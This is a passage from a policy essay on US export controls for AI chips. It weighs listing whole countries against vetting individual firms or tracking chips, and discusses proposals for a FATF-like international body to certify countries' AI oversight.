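Some of the November rule's low marks are more serious than others. A year's warning does little harm under FATF's system, because a bank can still close an account later, but it would give chip smugglers a year to stockpile. BIS therefore had a good reason to impose the licence requirement without notice. That reason doesn't explain why the rule has no criteria and no procedure for getting off the list, since BIS could have published both on the day the rule took effect.

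FATF's high marks also need some caution, because the table grades rules and not results.

### The case for listing countries

A country is harder to disguise than a company. A smuggler can register a new company in days, but the destination country stays the same, and a customs officer can read it on the shipping papers. Listing a firm takes longer than registering one. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. A successor with a new name and new owners would not be on the list, but it would need a licence for its first order to Malaysia.

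Listing also puts pressure on the authorities who can search warehouses and prosecute smugglers. BIS has few officers abroad and no police powers in Johor. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) reports that experts see a risk to the region's reputation, but also a chance to toughen oversight.

The threat is credible because the industry is so large. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. That looks too pessimistic given how much lenders still expect to lend, but a government could send inspectors without fully believing the prediction.

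A government can also misuse its leverage. Jenner & Block expected that new chip restrictions might help the United States in trade talks and other negotiations. If a country can get off the list by lowering its tariffs on American goods, it has less reason to catch smugglers. Sellers also learn less from the list, because a country might have been removed for improving its customs service or for signing a trade deal.

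### The case for judging firms or tracking chips

A country label carries little information about any one buyer. Suppose five in every 1,000 chip buyers in an ordinary country pass chips on illegally, and ten in every 1,000 do so in a listed country. BIS would be right that the listed country has twice the normal risk, but 990 of every 1,000 buyers there would be honest, and they might all need licences.

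Facts about the firm can be much more useful. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and soon became one of the region's largest buyers of Nvidia equipment. If a third of buyers with a similar profile were diverting chips, officials who examined 30 would expect to find ten diverters. To cover ten through a country list, they would have to process 1,000 applications.

BIS has tried relying mainly on firms. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a legal note, explains that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it suspended controls based on destination but kept the control on companies with a D:5 or Macau parent. The display of dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case took place during the next 18 months.

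This shows that a headquarters test can fail when the buyer on paper isn't Chinese. A country list might not have worked either, since people who set up dummy servers would presumably also lie on a licence application. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) makes the fair point that BIS has not shown how much of the problem it could solve with new licences and how much with better enforcement of the old ones.

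Tracking a chip's location avoids having to judge the country or the owner, but it can't detect when the chip is rented out, so someone still has to check customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares ways to oversee computing power, rates customer checks and cloud providers' usage records as strong fits for domestic regulation.

The two approaches suit different failures. If Malaysian customs officers don't inspect shipments, investigating one trading company after another won't solve the problem, but pressure on the government might. Restricting every other company in the country achieves little if customs officers do their job and a dishonest company gets past them. A government can't know which failure BIS thinks it has found unless BIS publishes its evidence.

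### Proposals for a FATF-like body

Researchers have suggested FATF as a model for overseeing AI since 2023, usually to spread safety standards rather than to deny chips to China. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible organisation that would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they did. It cites FATF as a body that monitors whole jurisdictions and in some cases checks enforcement. It also says future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate governance, in which case help with meeting the standards would be a way for poorer countries to gain access.

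Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of individual firms or AI projects. It would work in stages:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation examines each country's rules and certifies the countries that meet the standards.
3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
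4. Members can also restrict exports of specialised hardware to those countries.

The last stage would amount to tiered access to chips, with an international body doing the grading. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the research organisation GovAI, names FATF as one model, along with the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping.

Certification reverses FATF's default. A country that FATF hasn't examined faces no penalty, but an uncertified country would lose trade until assessors reached it. FATF and its regional bodies evaluated 120 countries in about nine years, or roughly 13 a year. At that rate, examining 195 countries would take:

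195 ÷ 13 = 15 years

The organisation could start with the few dozen countries that have large data centres and exempt the rest for a time, much as FATF prioritises countries with large financial sectors.

The import ban would be harder to enforce than the chip restrictions. A car might contain a part designed with the help of an AI model from an uncertified country, and a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at it. Chips are much easier to identify, and governments already license their export.

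Others have proposed something narrower. Egan and Heim wanted a FATF-like body to agree on common customer checks for cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that peer review on FATF's model could bring national rules closer together without a treaty, and FATF itself has operated without one from the start. The paper warns, however, that all such analogies have significant limits.

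China is the hardest problem for any of these bodies. It is a member of FATF and could in principle meet a safety standard for AI. If the new organisation certified China, the United States would have to sell it chips or ignore the certificate. If Washington ignored it, other governments would have less reason to believe that meeting the standard would get them chips.

A body of American allies would avoid that problem but would have less claim to be international. It would look much like the Diffusion Rule's top tier with assessors added. It would still be an improvement for a country like Poland, which BIS put in the middle tier without publishing any grades its government could dispute.
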